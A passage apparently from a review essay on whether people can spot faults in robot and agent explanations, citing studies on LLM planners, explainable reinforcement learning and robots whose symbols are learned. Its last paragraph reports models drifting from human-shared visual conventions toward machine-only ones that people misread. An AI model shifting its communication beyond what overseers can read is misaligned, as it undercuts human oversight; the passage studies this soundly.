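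Some robot and agent studies now use tasks that could reveal such a gap. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people rate a plan and also accept or reject it, so researchers can compare that decision with whether the plan works. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) gave explanations to 37 of 70 participants to test whether they would be better at identifying why an agent had failed, which is easier than noticing an unannounced fault. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm names a feature of the task that it is unsure about, which directs people's attention to a weakness instead of giving them reasons for confidence. The study tests whether people then give the robot better corrections.

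Researchers found the Pong fault by reading the agent's policy, but they had built the agent and had time to study its tree. Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who saw a system for a few minutes.

### Explanations in symbols that nobody chose

None of these studies tested symbols that a robot had discovered itself. The bottle robot learned the order of its actions, but people had defined and named the actions. The kitchen robot, the pancake robot and the rescue drone used goals and beliefs that people had written.

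When robots discover their symbols, researchers usually judge for themselves whether the symbols are readable. Keller and colleagues, for example, overlaid images of the states in which each learned predicate was true, gave every predicate a meaningful name, and described the resulting plans as fully interpretable. They knew the tasks and the learning method, so this doesn't show that a householder would choose the same names or could use them to spot a mistake. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robots, warns that explanations based on a plan are valid only for someone who knows the robot's internal model well. It is harder to know a model that well when it consists of codes.

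The closest evidence comes from outside robotics. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) studied visual symbols that steer vision-language models towards particular concepts. Seven people tried to tell which of two concepts each of the strongest symbols favoured, and they were right about 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They were right about 67% of the time with symbols that one model had chosen to communicate with another. But in a game about recursion that lasted several turns, their accuracy fell from 66.7% on the first turn's pictures to 44.4% on the last turn's, as the models moved from conventions that people share towards ones that worked better between machines. Seven people are too few to settle anything, but if a robot keeps refining its symbols to plan better, they could change in the same way, and the names people first gave them would gradually stop fitting.
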